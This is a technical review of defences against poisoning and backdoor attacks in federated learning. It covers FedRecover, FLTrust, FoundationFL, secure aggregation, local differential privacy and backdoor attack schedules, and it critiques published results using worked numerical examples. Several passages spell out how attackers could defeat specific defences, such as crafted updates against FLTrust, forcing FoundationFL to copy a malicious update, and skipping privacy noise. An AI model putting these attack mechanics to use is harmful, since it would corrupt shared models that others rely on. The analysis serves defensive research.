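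Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, shopping records (Purchase) and smartphone activity data from 30 people, with 20 per cent of clients malicious by default. All clients took part in every round and trained on one small batch each time. The paper calls one of its aggregation rules "FedAvg", but this is the plain average of these one-step updates, which this report calls FedSGD. On MNIST with trimmed mean, the recovered model misclassified 7 per cent of test images, close to the error rate of a model retrained from scratch. In a backdoor test with 40 attackers, FedRecover and retraining both cut the attack success rate from 100 to 1 per cent.

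Cao and colleagues also prove that the recovered model stays close to the retrained one. With a small learning rate, the distance between them eventually falls to about $2M/\mu$ or less, where $M$ is the largest error in any estimated update and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. The proof requires strongly convex losses, plain averaging and perfect detection, and they say its assumptions may not hold for neural networks. It also takes $M$ as given, so the guarantee is weak if clients' data make the estimates poor and $M$ large.

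### Incomplete recovery on harder data

Khan and colleagues couldn't obtain the code, so they wrote their own version. On MNIST, their version raised accuracy from 80 per cent after the attack to 91 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for training with only the honest clients. On Fashion-MNIST, it reached 72.7 per cent, compared with 75.2 per cent. These results resemble the original ones, although the re-test used a learning rate 100 times higher on MNIST and 10 times higher on Fashion-MNIST.

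Recovery ended 11 points short of training with only the honest clients on FEMNIST, and 19 points short on CIFAR-10. (The 2023 introduction gives a gap of 7 points for FEMNIST, probably because the warm-up was longer. Doubling $T_w$ from 10 to 20 raised accuracy from 72 to 75 per cent.) Even when nobody attacked at any stage, FedRecover lost 3 points on FEMNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10. The formula suggests that an attack widens the gap because a poisoned history lies further from the replayed training, so the server has to extrapolate over a greater distance $\hat w_t - \bar w_t$.

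The tests also differed in training algorithm and number of rounds. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST runs used FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, while FEMNIST used FedAvg for 200 and CIFAR-10 used FedAvg for 100. Ten rounds between corrections are 0.5 per cent of a 2,000-round run but 5 per cent of a 200-round run, so the model can move much further in the shorter run before the server corrects its estimates.

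A separate test on Fashion-MNIST avoids this problem, because it uses FedSGD for 500 rounds throughout and varies only the split.

| Split | Honest clients only | After the attack | After FedRecover |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCJ, $b=0.3$ | 85.2% | 78.7% | 78.3% |
| FCJ, $b=0.7$ | 85.2% | 61.1% | 72.6% |
| FCJ, $b=1.0$ | 84.6% | 35.8% | 46.9% |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.7$ | 84.7% | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.3$ | 85.0% | 73.7% | 71.7% |

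Khan and colleagues point out that the shortfall grows with heterogeneity under both splits. They don't mention that in three of the five rows the recovered model is slightly worse than the poisoned one.

FedRecover also depends on the list of attackers it receives. When the list missed 30 per cent of attackers and wrongly included 30 per cent of honest clients, FedRecover reached 67 per cent accuracy on FEMNIST, compared with 82 per cent without an attack. When both error rates were 50 per cent, it reached 59 per cent, only two points above the poisoned model.

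That comparison is harsh on FedRecover because some of the damage comes from the detector's mistakes. The test began with 60 attackers among 300 clients. If the detector misses half the attackers and wrongly removes half the honest clients, 30 attackers and 120 honest clients remain. Attackers still make up 20 per cent of the clients, so retraining from scratch would face the same attack with half the honest data. Cao and colleagues made a fairer comparison on MNIST by giving FedRecover and retraining the same faulty list of attackers. The two methods were almost equally accurate except when the server used plain averaging and the detector missed at least 40 per cent of attackers. Nobody has reported that comparison for FEMNIST.

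### How the training algorithm creates the damage

FedRecover is only useful if an attack does enough damage to be worth repairing. On MNIST, most of that damage disappeared when Khan and colleagues replaced 2,000 rounds of FedSGD with 50 rounds of tuned FedAvg. The table shows the results for trimmed mean on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Training algorithm | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
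| MNIST | FedSGD, original paper | 96% | 81% |
| MNIST | FedSGD, re-test | 92% | 80% |
| MNIST | FedAvg | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FedSGD, re-test | 75.2% | 64% |
| Fashion-MNIST | FedAvg, mildest to most uneven FCJ split | 89 to 84% | 84 to 75% |
| FEMNIST | FedAvg | 82% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 82% | 50% |

The attacker's smaller number of rounds, which is the reason Khan and colleagues give, may not be the whole explanation. Slow training may also stop before the model has finished learning, so an attack that merely delays learning looks like one that ruins the model. Suppose the error on MNIST falls exponentially from 90 per cent (random guessing among ten digits) to 4 per cent in 2,000 rounds. An attack that halves the speed of learning would leave an error of

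$$\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.04} \approx 0.19$$

after the same number of rounds, which is an accuracy of 81 per cent, the same as in the original experiment. Real training curves aren't exactly exponential, and this agreement doesn't prove that the attack only caused a delay. Researchers could find out by letting the attacked run continue for another 2,000 rounds.

The learning rate also affects how FedSGD compares with FedAvg. On Fashion-MNIST, FedSGD reached only 75.2 per cent accuracy after 2,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.003, but about 85 per cent after 500 rounds with a rate of 0.1. FedAvg reached 87 per cent. Most of FedAvg's apparent advantage on this dataset, at least without an attack, therefore comes from tuning. Raising FedSGD's learning rate could remove much of the weakness that makes a new defence look necessary.

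Faster training doesn't solve the problem on harder data. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, there is still a lot of damage to repair, but FedRecover falls furthest short on these two datasets.

### Retraining with the same number of rounds

Cao and colleagues measure FedRecover's savings against a full retraining run. A stricter comparison gives retraining the same number of exact updates as FedRecover. Cao and colleagues ran a very similar test, in which the server used only the exact rounds and skipped the estimated ones. Khan and colleagues made the stricter comparison with FedAvg on FEMNIST.

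| Setting | Exact rounds | Accuracy from exact rounds alone | Accuracy with FedRecover |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one small batch per round | About 222 of 2,000 | 39% | 93% |
| FEMNIST, FedAvg | 40 of 200 | About 80% | About 76% |

FedRecover's estimates add 54 points of accuracy when training is slow, but when training is fast they leave the model four points less accurate than training for 40 rounds and stopping. The two rows use different datasets, but the FEMNIST runs also show that most of the accuracy comes from the 20 warm-up rounds, which bring the model to 73 per cent. The other 180 rounds add only about three points. FedRecover reaches 81 per cent if the server requests exact updates every third round, but that takes about 85 exact rounds, and 85 rounds of ordinary training with the honest clients do slightly better.

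Cao and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They also retrained from scratch on MNIST with clients training on more batches per round, and found that retraining needed fewer rounds than FedRecover above about 30 batches. With 50 batches, retraining cut communication by 35 per cent but required over 30 times as much computation from clients. This is a fair defence of FedRecover with one-batch rounds, but it doesn't help in the FEMNIST comparison, where both methods use FedAvg and an exact round requires the same work from a client in either.

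### When clients take part only occasionally

Most phones take part too rarely to leave a usable history. In an example from Khan and colleagues, the server selects 10 of 1,000 clients in each of 1,000 rounds, so a client sends about ten updates, one every hundred rounds. FLDetector needs a client's update from the previous round, but the chance that a client takes part in two given successive rounds is 1 in 10,000. Over the training run, fewer than a tenth of the clients would ever take part in two successive rounds.

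Cao and colleagues write that FedRecover also works when the server selects only some clients, but they describe and test it with all clients taking part in every round. To estimate a client's curvature, the server needs rounds in which it has both an old and a new exact update from that client. If the server selected 1 per cent of clients per round, 82 per cent of clients would have no stored update from any of the 20 warm-up rounds. *SecureAFL* (2026) adapts the idea to systems in which clients report one at a time, with the server estimating the other clients' updates from their history. The server still has to collect that history first, and the paper acknowledges that the estimates for malicious clients remain malicious.

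Storage grows with the number of clients, the number of rounds and the size of the model. Khan and colleagues needed about 200 GB for one MNIST run with FedSGD, and Cao and colleagues also report using up to 200 GB. Cao and colleagues estimate 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds with a small image model. The training algorithm also matters, because 50 rounds of FedAvg would need a fortieth of the space needed for 2,000 rounds of FedSGD. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reduces the burden by keeping only the more important updates and returning to an early model that the attack has barely affected, instead of restarting from the beginning.

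### The case for stable federations

The designers of both methods could reply that hospitals and banks do take part in every round, and that failure on phones is no reason to reject a defence meant for silos. Khan and colleagues accept that cross-silo systems are widely used. An operator can easily check whether membership is stable, and 200 GB of disk space is cheap for an organisation that runs a data centre. Researchers also continue to develop the approach. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes a single system that combines the same kind of detection and recovery.

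This reply answers the objection about sampling and most of the objection about storage. It doesn't answer the failures on FEMNIST, because all 300 writers in Khan and colleagues' tests took part in every round, which gave both methods the stable membership they need. Hospitals may also differ from one another at least as much as writers do.

The reply also weakens the original reason for FedRecover. Cao and colleagues argue that retraining may be too demanding for phones and other small devices, but those devices are the least likely to have a usable history. A hospital that can take part in every round can probably manage another 40 rounds. It may also object to a server keeping all its updates, since Cao and colleagues concede that anyone who broke into the server after training could learn more from the stored history.

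FedRecover could still be worth using in a stable federation where even well-tuned training takes thousands of rounds, for example because clients can do only a little work between rounds. The MNIST result with one batch per round suggests that the savings there could be large, but none of the re-tests covers such a case with heterogeneous data. Before building the storage, an operator could use a similar public dataset to compare FedRecover with training for only as many rounds as it would request exact updates, to see whether its estimates improve the model.

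## FLTrust: a defence that needs clean data at the server

A server that can't rely on its clients' histories, or on their similarity to one another, needs other evidence about which updates are honest. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) uses a small clean dataset that the server collects itself, called the root dataset. The method keeps no record of earlier rounds, so in principle it also suits phones that take part only once.

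### Scoring updates by direction

In each round, the server trains the current model on the root dataset as a client would and obtains its own update $g_0$. It then processes each client's update $g_i$ in three steps:

1. It computes the cosine similarity $c_i$ between $g_i$ and $g_0$, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and $-1$ if they are opposite. The client's trust score is $c_i$, or zero if $c_i$ is negative.
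2. It rescales $g_i$ to the length of $g_0$.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j \max(c_j,0)}\sum_i \max(c_i,0)\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's update is $(1, 0)$.

| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1.6, 1.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
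| Unusual but honest | (−0.3, 0.4) | −0.6 | 0 | Ignored |
| Malicious | (−8, −6) | −0.8 | 0 | Ignored |

The plain average is $(-2.23, -1.47)$, which moves both parameters the wrong way. FLTrust returns $(0.8, 0.6)$, but it gives the unusual client zero weight, as it does the malicious one. If the root dataset contained some examples like the unusual client's, the server's update might be $(0.6, 0.8)$. The scores would then be 0.96, 0.28 and 0, so the unusual client would have some influence.

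An attacker who knows that the server's update is $(1, 0)$ can do better by sending $(0.6, -0.8)$. This update gets a trust score of 0.6, and the weighted average becomes $(0.71, 0)$, so the second parameter no longer changes.

Such attacks are limited regardless of the number of attackers. Every update with nonzero weight has a positive cosine with $g_0$ and the same length as $g_0$, so the aggregate can never point against the server's update or be longer than it. The limit of one half on the malicious fraction does not apply to FLTrust, because that limit is for rules that use only the clients' messages and FLTrust also uses the server's clean data. Its protection, however, depends on $g_0$ being a good reference.

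Cao and colleagues also prove that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one, however many clients are malicious. They assume a strongly convex loss, one local step per round, and root and client data drawn from the same distribution. The remaining error is proportional to

$$\sigma_1\sqrt{\frac{2}{|D_0|}}\,\sqrt{d\log 6+\log(3/\delta)}$$

where $|D_0|$ is the size of the root dataset, $d$ the number of parameters, $\sigma_1$ a measure of noise in the gradient and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the bound fails. One of their smallest models classifies smartphone activity data with about 3,400 parameters. With 100 root examples, the factor multiplying $\sigma_1$ is about 11. Reducing it to 1 would take some 12,000 examples, more than the whole dataset contains, so the theorem doesn't explain why 100 examples are enough in the experiments.

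### The original tests

Cao and colleagues used 100 clients for most datasets, 20 per cent of them malicious. Every client took one local step in every round, as in FedSGD, and most splits were FCJ with $b=0.5$. The server's 100 examples were a random sample of the clients' clean training data, removed from the clients beforehand.

On CIFAR-10, an attack designed to defeat trimmed mean raised the error to 81 per cent with plain averaging, 72 per cent with trimmed mean and 75 per cent with the median. With FLTrust, the error was 20 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for plain averaging without an attack. An adaptive attack designed against FLTrust did no more damage. On heterogeneous MNIST data, a model trained only on the root dataset had an error of 21 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for FLTrust, so the clients' contribution was also necessary.

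In tests on MNIST with root datasets of 50 to 500 examples, 100 examples were enough, and more helped only slightly. It is less clear what share of malicious clients FLTrust can tolerate. Cao and colleagues write that it withstands up to 90 per cent on heterogeneous MNIST data, including under the adaptive attack, but in a comparison across datasets they give "over 40%" for the same data and attack. The figures for the other datasets in that comparison range from 40 to just over 60 per cent.

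They also tested root datasets with too many examples of one class. Each cell gives the error without an attack, then the error under the adaptive attack.

| Dataset | Balanced root data | 40% from one class | 60% from one class | 80% from one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, heterogeneous | 5 / 6% | 6 / 8% | 8 / 13% | 11 / 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11 / 14% | 12 / 16% | 15 / 90% | 16 / 90% |
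| CIFAR-10 | 18 / 20% | 18 / 27% | 21 / 68% | 90 / 90% |
| Smartphone activity | 4 / 5% | 6 / 6% | 6 / 9% | 7 / 48% |
| Tissue images | 10 / 13% | 11 / 14% | 13 / 89% | 13 / 89% |

Moderate imbalance does little harm, which supports the designers' claim that the root data needn't match the clients' exactly. But the defence can fail while accuracy without an attack barely changes. When 60 per cent of the root data comes from one class of tissue, the error without an attack is only three points higher than with balanced data, but the error under attack rises from 13 to 89 per cent. An operator who tested the system only under normal conditions would probably think it was safe.

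The experiment doesn't separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of scarcity. If 60 of 100 examples come from one of ten classes, each of the others has only four or five. A larger root dataset with the same imbalance might work better, but Cao and colleagues varied the size only with balanced data. They also took all the root images from the same source as the clients' images, so the test doesn't cover a server whose data come from a different scanner or a different group of people.

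### FLTrust in an independent benchmark

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues uses a Dirichlet split for its heterogeneous data, so it is a useful check on results obtained mostly with FCJ. Under untargeted attacks, FLTrust had the highest average accuracy of the 17 defences, with 92.0 per cent on MNIST and 72.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. The table compares FLTrust with DnC, the filter that came second on both datasets.

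| Dataset and training algorithm | Split | Plain average | DnC | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedSGD | i.i.d. | 71.2% | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| MNIST, FedSGD | Heterogeneous | 47.0% | 66.1% | 88.3% |
| MNIST, FedOpt | i.i.d. | 75.1% | 97.6% | 93.3% |
| MNIST, FedOpt | Heterogeneous | 56.5% | 74.5% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD | i.i.d. | 57.4% | 75.2% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD | Heterogeneous | 51.1% | 52.3% | 69.3% |
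| CIFAR-10, FedOpt | i.i.d. | 63.5% | 76.5% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-10, FedOpt | Heterogeneous | 56.8% | 75.4% | 70.8% |

FLTrust's advantage is greatest where clients' data differ, as expected of a rule that doesn't compare clients with one another. On i.i.d. data it is no better than DnC, and on CIFAR-10 with several local passes per round it is slightly worse than DnC on both splits.

The benchmark favours FLTrust in two ways. First, the server's data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is the situation FLTrust was designed for and which Zhang and colleagues say partly explains its success. Second, none of their eight untargeted attacks was designed specifically to beat FLTrust, and they didn't include Guo and colleagues' pill attack, which can defeat it.

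The backdoor results depend much more on the dataset. Across seven data-poisoning and backdoor attacks, FLTrust's average attack success rate was 18.8 per cent on MNIST, the lowest of any defence, but 46.3 per cent on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 9.0 per cent for Krum and 57.9 per cent for undefended averaging. Cao and colleagues had reported at most 3 per cent for FLTrust on every dataset, including CIFAR-10.

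The choice of attack probably explains much of this difference. Cao and colleagues tested one backdoor attack, in which malicious clients multiply their updates by the number of clients, and FLTrust's rescaling removes that advantage. Some of the benchmark's attacks only add images with a trigger to the training data. A client that also trains on ordinary images can send an update that points in largely the same direction as the server's own update, and the server can't use a root dataset without triggers to detect the harmful part.

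### Where the clean data would come from

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, make two objections to relying on clean data at the server. The server can hardly know the distribution of its clients' data, so it can't collect a matching sample. Holding such data could also infringe privacy, which federated learning is supposed to protect. Minghong Fang, the first author, had taken the opposite view four years earlier as joint first author of the FLTrust paper.

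The FLTrust paper argues that a hundred hand-labelled examples are cheap. A company can pay people to label digits, and Google asked its employees to type with Gboard to create data for next-word prediction. This largely answers the privacy objection, because employees or paid volunteers can agree to share their data, while the clients' data stay with the clients.

Using employees' data is a weaker answer to the objection about distribution, because Google's employees may not type like its users, and measuring the difference would require the users' private text. The original experiments avoided the problem by sampling the server's data from the clients' data, which a real server can't do.

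The effort of collecting a root dataset also depends on the task. A hundred examples provide ten for each digit, but only one for each of the 100 classes in the Purchase shopping records. Tissue images need a specialist to label them. The hospitals in a federation could ask one member to supply the examples, but the others would then have to trust that member. Cao and colleagues concede that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the root dataset.

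### FoundationFL: synthetic updates instead of server data

Fang and colleagues propose FoundationFL, in which the server makes extra updates from the ones it has received. For each parameter, it notes the largest and smallest values that any client sent, which gives two extreme vectors, $g_{\max}$ and $g_{\min}$. Each client's score is its distance to the nearer of the two:

$$s_i = \min\{\lVert g_i-g_{\max}\rVert,\ \lVert g_i-g_{\min}\rVert\}$$

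The server makes copies of the highest-scoring update, by default half as many as there are clients. It then applies trimmed mean or the median to the clients' updates and the copies together. The copies make the set more uniform, which is meant to reduce the influence of outliers.

In the main tests, 20 per cent of clients were malicious, and all took part in every round. The table shows error rates for trimmed mean alone and within FoundationFL. The attack columns give the range over six untargeted attacks.

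| Dataset | Trimmed mean, no attack | Trimmed mean, under attack | FoundationFL, no attack | FoundationFL, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6% | 6–27% | 5% | 5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21% | 23–47% | 18% | 18–20% |
| Smartphone activity | 7% | 7–26% | 5% | 5–9% |
| Purchase | 21% | 21–47% | 17% | 17–22% |

These results are about as good as FLTrust's on similar data, and FoundationFL needs no root dataset. But copying an update adds no information about which clients are honest. In the earlier example of eleven hospitals, two attackers send $-5$ for a parameter, four honest hospitals send 0 and five send $1.8$, so the honest average is 1. Trimmed mean alone, removing two values from each end, gives 0.77. FoundationFL picks 0 as the value furthest from both extremes and adds five copies of it. This gives more weight to the honest hospitals that sent 0 and less to those that sent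 $1.8$, so trimmed mean then gives 0.45.

Under the published formula, attackers can also make the server copy their own update. Suppose 98 of 100 clients send $(1, 1)$, and two attackers send $(10, -10)$ and $(-10, 10)$. The extreme vectors are then $(10, 10)$ and $(-10, -10)$. Each malicious update is 20 away from both, while an honest update is only 12.7 away from the nearer one. The server therefore makes 50 copies of a malicious update. If it trims 20 values from each end, 31 malicious values remain for each parameter, giving either $(3.5, -2.1)$ or $(-2.1, 3.5)$, depending on which attacker it copied. Trimmed mean without the copies would have returned exactly $(1, 1)$, and so would the median version of FoundationFL.

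The server would usually select large random noise from several attackers for the same reason. Yet Fang and colleagues report an error of only 5 per cent on MNIST under such noise, so the code they tested may differ from the formula. Their convergence proof doesn't resolve this, because it assumes that the server generates the synthetic updates from a clean dataset with the same distribution as the clients' data. That assumption excludes the case in which the server copies an attacker. They say they make it only for the theory, but they criticise FLTrust for relying on the same one.

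### When the server sees only a sum

Like most defences, FLTrust and FoundationFL need to see each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. In a simple version of the protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. The vectors cancel in the sum, so the server learns the total but can't compute the cosine or length of any single client's update. An operator who uses secure aggregation to protect clients' privacy may therefore have to give up the defence that looked best in tests without it.

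Cryptography can restore some of these defences, but it requires more computation. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that sorting and comparing hidden values is computationally demanding, because the steps would leak information if they varied with the data. They list several systems that accept this extra computation, including PRFL, which combines FLTrust with multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without seeing one another's inputs.

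Lesaignoux and colleagues' own system, from September 2026, addresses a different threat, a dishonest server in a cross-silo federation. The server sees every update in plain form, and the system does not cover secure aggregation. The server adds up the clients' updates, measures each one's cosine similarity to the sum, drops those below a threshold and takes a weighted average of the rest. Clients publish cryptographic commitments to their updates, and the server publishes proofs that it followed these steps. Outsiders can check the proofs without learning the updates or how many clients the server rejected. Hiding this information also gives attackers less feedback for tuning their updates to the threshold. Lesaignoux and colleagues report an average accuracy loss below 4 per cent under the attacks they tested, and they could generate and check the proofs within minutes.

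This filter needs no clean data, but its reference comes from the same clients it filters. Suppose all updates have length 1, and 60 honest clients have an average cosine of 0.3 with the direction of their own sum. That sum has length 18. If 40 attackers all send the opposite direction, the sum of all updates points in their direction with length 22, so the server keeps the attackers and drops most of the honest clients. If the honest clients agreed more closely, with an average cosine of 0.8, their sum would have length 48 and the same attack would fail. Keeping malicious clients below the system's limit of half is therefore not sufficient on heterogeneous data. The attack wouldn't change FLTrust's reference in either case.

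### When every client adds noise

Local differential privacy protects clients by having each one add random noise before sending anything. A parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much a report can reveal about any one training example, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) attack three such protocols on three datasets with two types of neural network. They use Multi-Krum and trimmed mean as defences.

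In the basic attack from Wang and colleagues, malicious clients train to increase the loss instead of reducing it. A stronger version estimates the honest clients' model and calculates what the attackers must send for the average to reach a chosen target. Adaptive versions add constraints to get the malicious updates past the two defences, and Wang and colleagues report that these versions can significantly degrade the model. Such an attack is also harder to undo than usual, because honest clients may have used up their privacy allowance and so be unable to train again.

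One of the three protocols, LDP-FL, shows how noise can help an attacker. The server sets a range from $c-r$ to $c+r$ for each parameter. An honest client never sends its true value $w$, but one of two values outside the range:

$$c \pm Kr, \qquad K = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

An honest client chooses between two values at random, with probabilities that make the average equal $w$. A malicious client can skip the random choice and always send the value it prefers. The server can't identify the malicious client from a single value, because honest clients send the same two values.

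If honest clients push a parameter toward the top of its range with an average pull of $r$ each, and each attacker pulls the other way with $Kr$, then under a plain average the attackers cancel the honest clients when they make up $1/(1+K)$ of all clients.

| Setting | $K$ | Malicious share needed |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, values limited to the range | 1 | 50% |
| $\varepsilon = 1$ | 2.16 | 32% |
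| $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 20 | 5% |

Stronger privacy therefore lets a smaller group of attackers stop the model from learning. Attackers lose this advantage if they have to apply the random choice correctly, so the threat depends partly on whether clients can tamper with the privacy software. Wang and colleagues consider both cases.

Noise would also distort FLTrust's scores. In LDPSGD, another of the protocols, a client limits each example's gradient to length $C$, averages over a batch and adds Gaussian noise. With a million parameters, a batch of 64 and a noise multiplier of 1, the noise is about 16 times as long as the longest possible honest gradient. Even a client whose true gradient points exactly in the server's direction would have a cosine of only about 0.06. An attacker who skips the noise and sends an update at 45 degrees to the server's would score 0.71, as much as 11 honest clients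 together. Ten such attackers among 100 clients would have more weight than the other 90. FLTrust did well in its original tests with clean server data and the same 10 per cent malicious fraction.

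## Backdoors: results that change with when attackers take part

FLTrust stopped a backdoor attack in which the attackers enlarged their updates, but on CIFAR-10 it did far worse against attackers who only added triggered images to their training data. The method that suits an attacker depends largely on how often it takes part. An attacker that takes part only once has to plant the backdoor in that round, while one that returns often can build it slowly from updates of ordinary size.

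### Attack schedules

In a single-shot attack, the malicious clients take part in only one round and enlarge their updates until the average is close to the attacker's own model. In a fixed-frequency attack, a malicious client takes part at regular intervals, such as every tenth round. A multi-shot attack lasts for many rounds. In some papers, this means that every malicious client takes part in every round of the attack. In others, the server chooses clients at random, so malicious clients attack only when they are chosen.

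The schedules differ greatly in how many malicious updates reach the server. The table assumes that four of 100 clients are malicious and that the server selects ten clients in each of 300 rounds.

| Schedule | Malicious updates | Rounds with all four attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Single-shot, all four together | 4, enlarged | 1 |
| One attacker every tenth round | 30 | 0 |
| Random sampling | About 120 | Almost certainly 0 |
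| All four in every round | 1,200 | 300 |

Under random sampling, all four attackers take part in the same round about once in 18,700 rounds. A paper that states only that 4 per cent of clients are malicious could be describing any of these rows. *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviews 19 studies of backdoors that several clients plant together. Most of the studies report how many clients the attacker controls but not how many of those clients take part in each round. Twelve of the 19 also report no attack-free period after the last malicious update, so they can't show whether the backdoor lasts.

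*Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* (2024) explains that attackers enlarge their updates to keep honest updates in the same round from overwriting the backdoor. It also finds that enlarging an update can badly damage the model's ordinary accuracy, which may give the attack away.

### One trigger, two schedules

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested the same trigger under two schedules in *BackFed*, a benchmark with 14 attacks and 17 defences. Their main image experiment divides CIFAR-10 among 100 clients by a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the server selects ten clients per round. They first trained a ResNet-18 for 2,000 rounds without attackers, to an accuracy of 74 per cent, and then for another 300 rounds with the defence switched on. The multi-shot attack lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without attacks.

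Ten per cent of the clients are malicious, and the multi-shot attack uses random sampling. In each batch of 64 images, a malicious client puts the trigger on 20 and gives them the attacker's label. The fixed trigger is a 5-by-5-pixel patch. Dao and colleagues report the average attack success rate (ASR) over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest ASR in any round, and the backdoor's lifespan, meaning the number of rounds the ASR stays above 50 per cent after the attack.

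The table gives the average ASR for the fixed trigger. RFA approximates the geometric median of the updates. For each parameter, Robust Learning Rate (RLR) reverses the change if too few clients agree on its direction.

| Rule | Multi-shot | Single-shot | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLR | 11.3% | 0.0% | 11.3% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% | 59.5% |
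| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| RFA | 81.0% | 23.3% | 81.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 82.6% |
| Plain average | 58.2% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Krum ranks first and trimmed mean second to last under the multi-shot attack, but trimmed mean beats Krum by 75 points under the single-shot attack. The choice between them would therefore depend on which attack a paper tested. The last column is the relevant one for an operator who can't predict the schedule, and its ranking differs from both. Krum falls to fourth, while the median, fifth under each schedule, rises to third because it doesn't fail severely under either.

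RLR came first, but its low average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the multi-shot run hides a peak of 100 per cent, meaning that the backdoor worked on every image at some point. RLR can also greatly reduce accuracy when there is no attack. On FEMNIST, it reached 27.9 per cent, compared with 74.8 per cent for the plain average and 73.3 per cent for norm clipping. Honest writers' updates often move a parameter in different directions, and RLR treats this disagreement as a sign of poisoning.

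Norm clipping is the best rule on this list that keeps the model accurate, but under the multi-shot attack it lowers the ASR by only nine points compared with no defence.

### Why the results reverse

A small example shows why norm clipping and trimmed mean do well against one attack schedule and badly against the other. Suppose the trigger works once one parameter has risen by 1. Nine honest clients, whose data don't contain the trigger, send updates of $-0.5, -0.4, -0.2, -0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4$ and $0.5$, which sum to zero. One attacker sends either 10 in a single round or $0.3$ in each of many rounds.

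| Rule | Change after one update of 10 | Change per round with updates of 0.3 | Rounds needed at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.00 | 0.030 | 34 |
| Norm clipping at 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 34 |
| Trimmed mean, one value from each end | 0.06 | 0.038 | 27 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.050 | 20 |

All three defences stop the enlarged update because it is too long or too extreme, but the small update is neither. Norm clipping leaves it unchanged, and trimmed mean discards two honest values instead of the attacker's, so the attacker's value counts for an eighth of the result rather than a tenth. Honest training would undo some of the change between rounds, so a real backdoor would need longer than the table suggests. The attacker still has plenty of time, because with ten malicious clients among 100, about 200 of the 300 rounds include at least one attacker.

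Krum handles the small update better. In the example, it picks an honest client's update, so the attacker contributes nothing in that round. If poisoned updates lie slightly further from the rest than honest ones do, Krum will rarely choose them, and the honest updates it chooses in between can erase their effect.

Krum's failure in the single-shot test is harder to explain. Dao and colleagues write that the enlarged updates are far from the honest ones but close to each other, which leads Krum to select them. This requires many attackers in the same round. With ten clients and $f = 3$, the highest value that Krum's condition allows, Krum scores each client by its distances to its five nearest neighbours. An attacker's five nearest neighbours can all be other attackers only if at least six of the ten clients are malicious. With fewer, the attacker's score includes at least one distant honest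 update, which makes it very large.

But six attackers would defeat trimmed mean too. It can discard at most four values from each end, so if six clients send much the same extreme value, some of those values remain. Yet trimmed mean's ASR was only 0.8 per cent. Perhaps the two runs had different numbers of attackers, or the server ran Krum outside its condition. With $f = 5$, for instance, each score covers only three neighbours, so four attackers would be enough to defeat Krum.

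The preprint doesn't fully explain the single-shot attack. It states that all malicious clients take part in the single-shot round, but if ten per cent of the 100 clients are malicious and each round has ten clients, that round would have no honest clients. It is also unclear what an average over the last 30 rounds of the attack means when the attack lasts one round.

On FEMNIST, where the server selects 30 of 3,550 clients per round, trimmed mean's result reverses again, with an ASR of 85.6 per cent under the multi-shot attack and 0.5 per cent under the single-shot one. Krum's result does not reverse, with ASRs of 0.2 and 0.6 per cent respectively. Accomplices could fill an attacker's neighbourhood only if at least 16 of the 30 clients were malicious, which is consistent with Krum's result. The reversal for trimmed mean therefore has a clear mechanism and appears on two datasets, while Krum's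 appears on only one, in a test with an unstated number of attackers.

Since different rules fail under different schedules, an operator might want to combine two of them. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) combines two defences that rest on different principles. A combination still needs its own tests. For example, if a server clipped updates before applying Krum, the clipping would bring enlarged malicious updates closer to the honest ones without moving the malicious ones apart, and Krum could become more likely to choose a malicious update.

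### An attack fitted to synchronised attackers

Attacks can depend on a schedule as much as defences do. In 2020, Xie and colleagues published the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger, such as one of four small bars, and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. They reported that this was more effective, longer-lasting and harder to detect than one attacker with the complete trigger. In their multi-shot image experiments, all the attackers took part in every round.

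Dao and colleagues replaced this schedule with random sampling and gave both attacks the same number of trigger pixels. With plain averaging, the results were the opposite of the original ones.

| Dataset | Complete trigger | DBA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average ASR | 58.2% | 37.8% |
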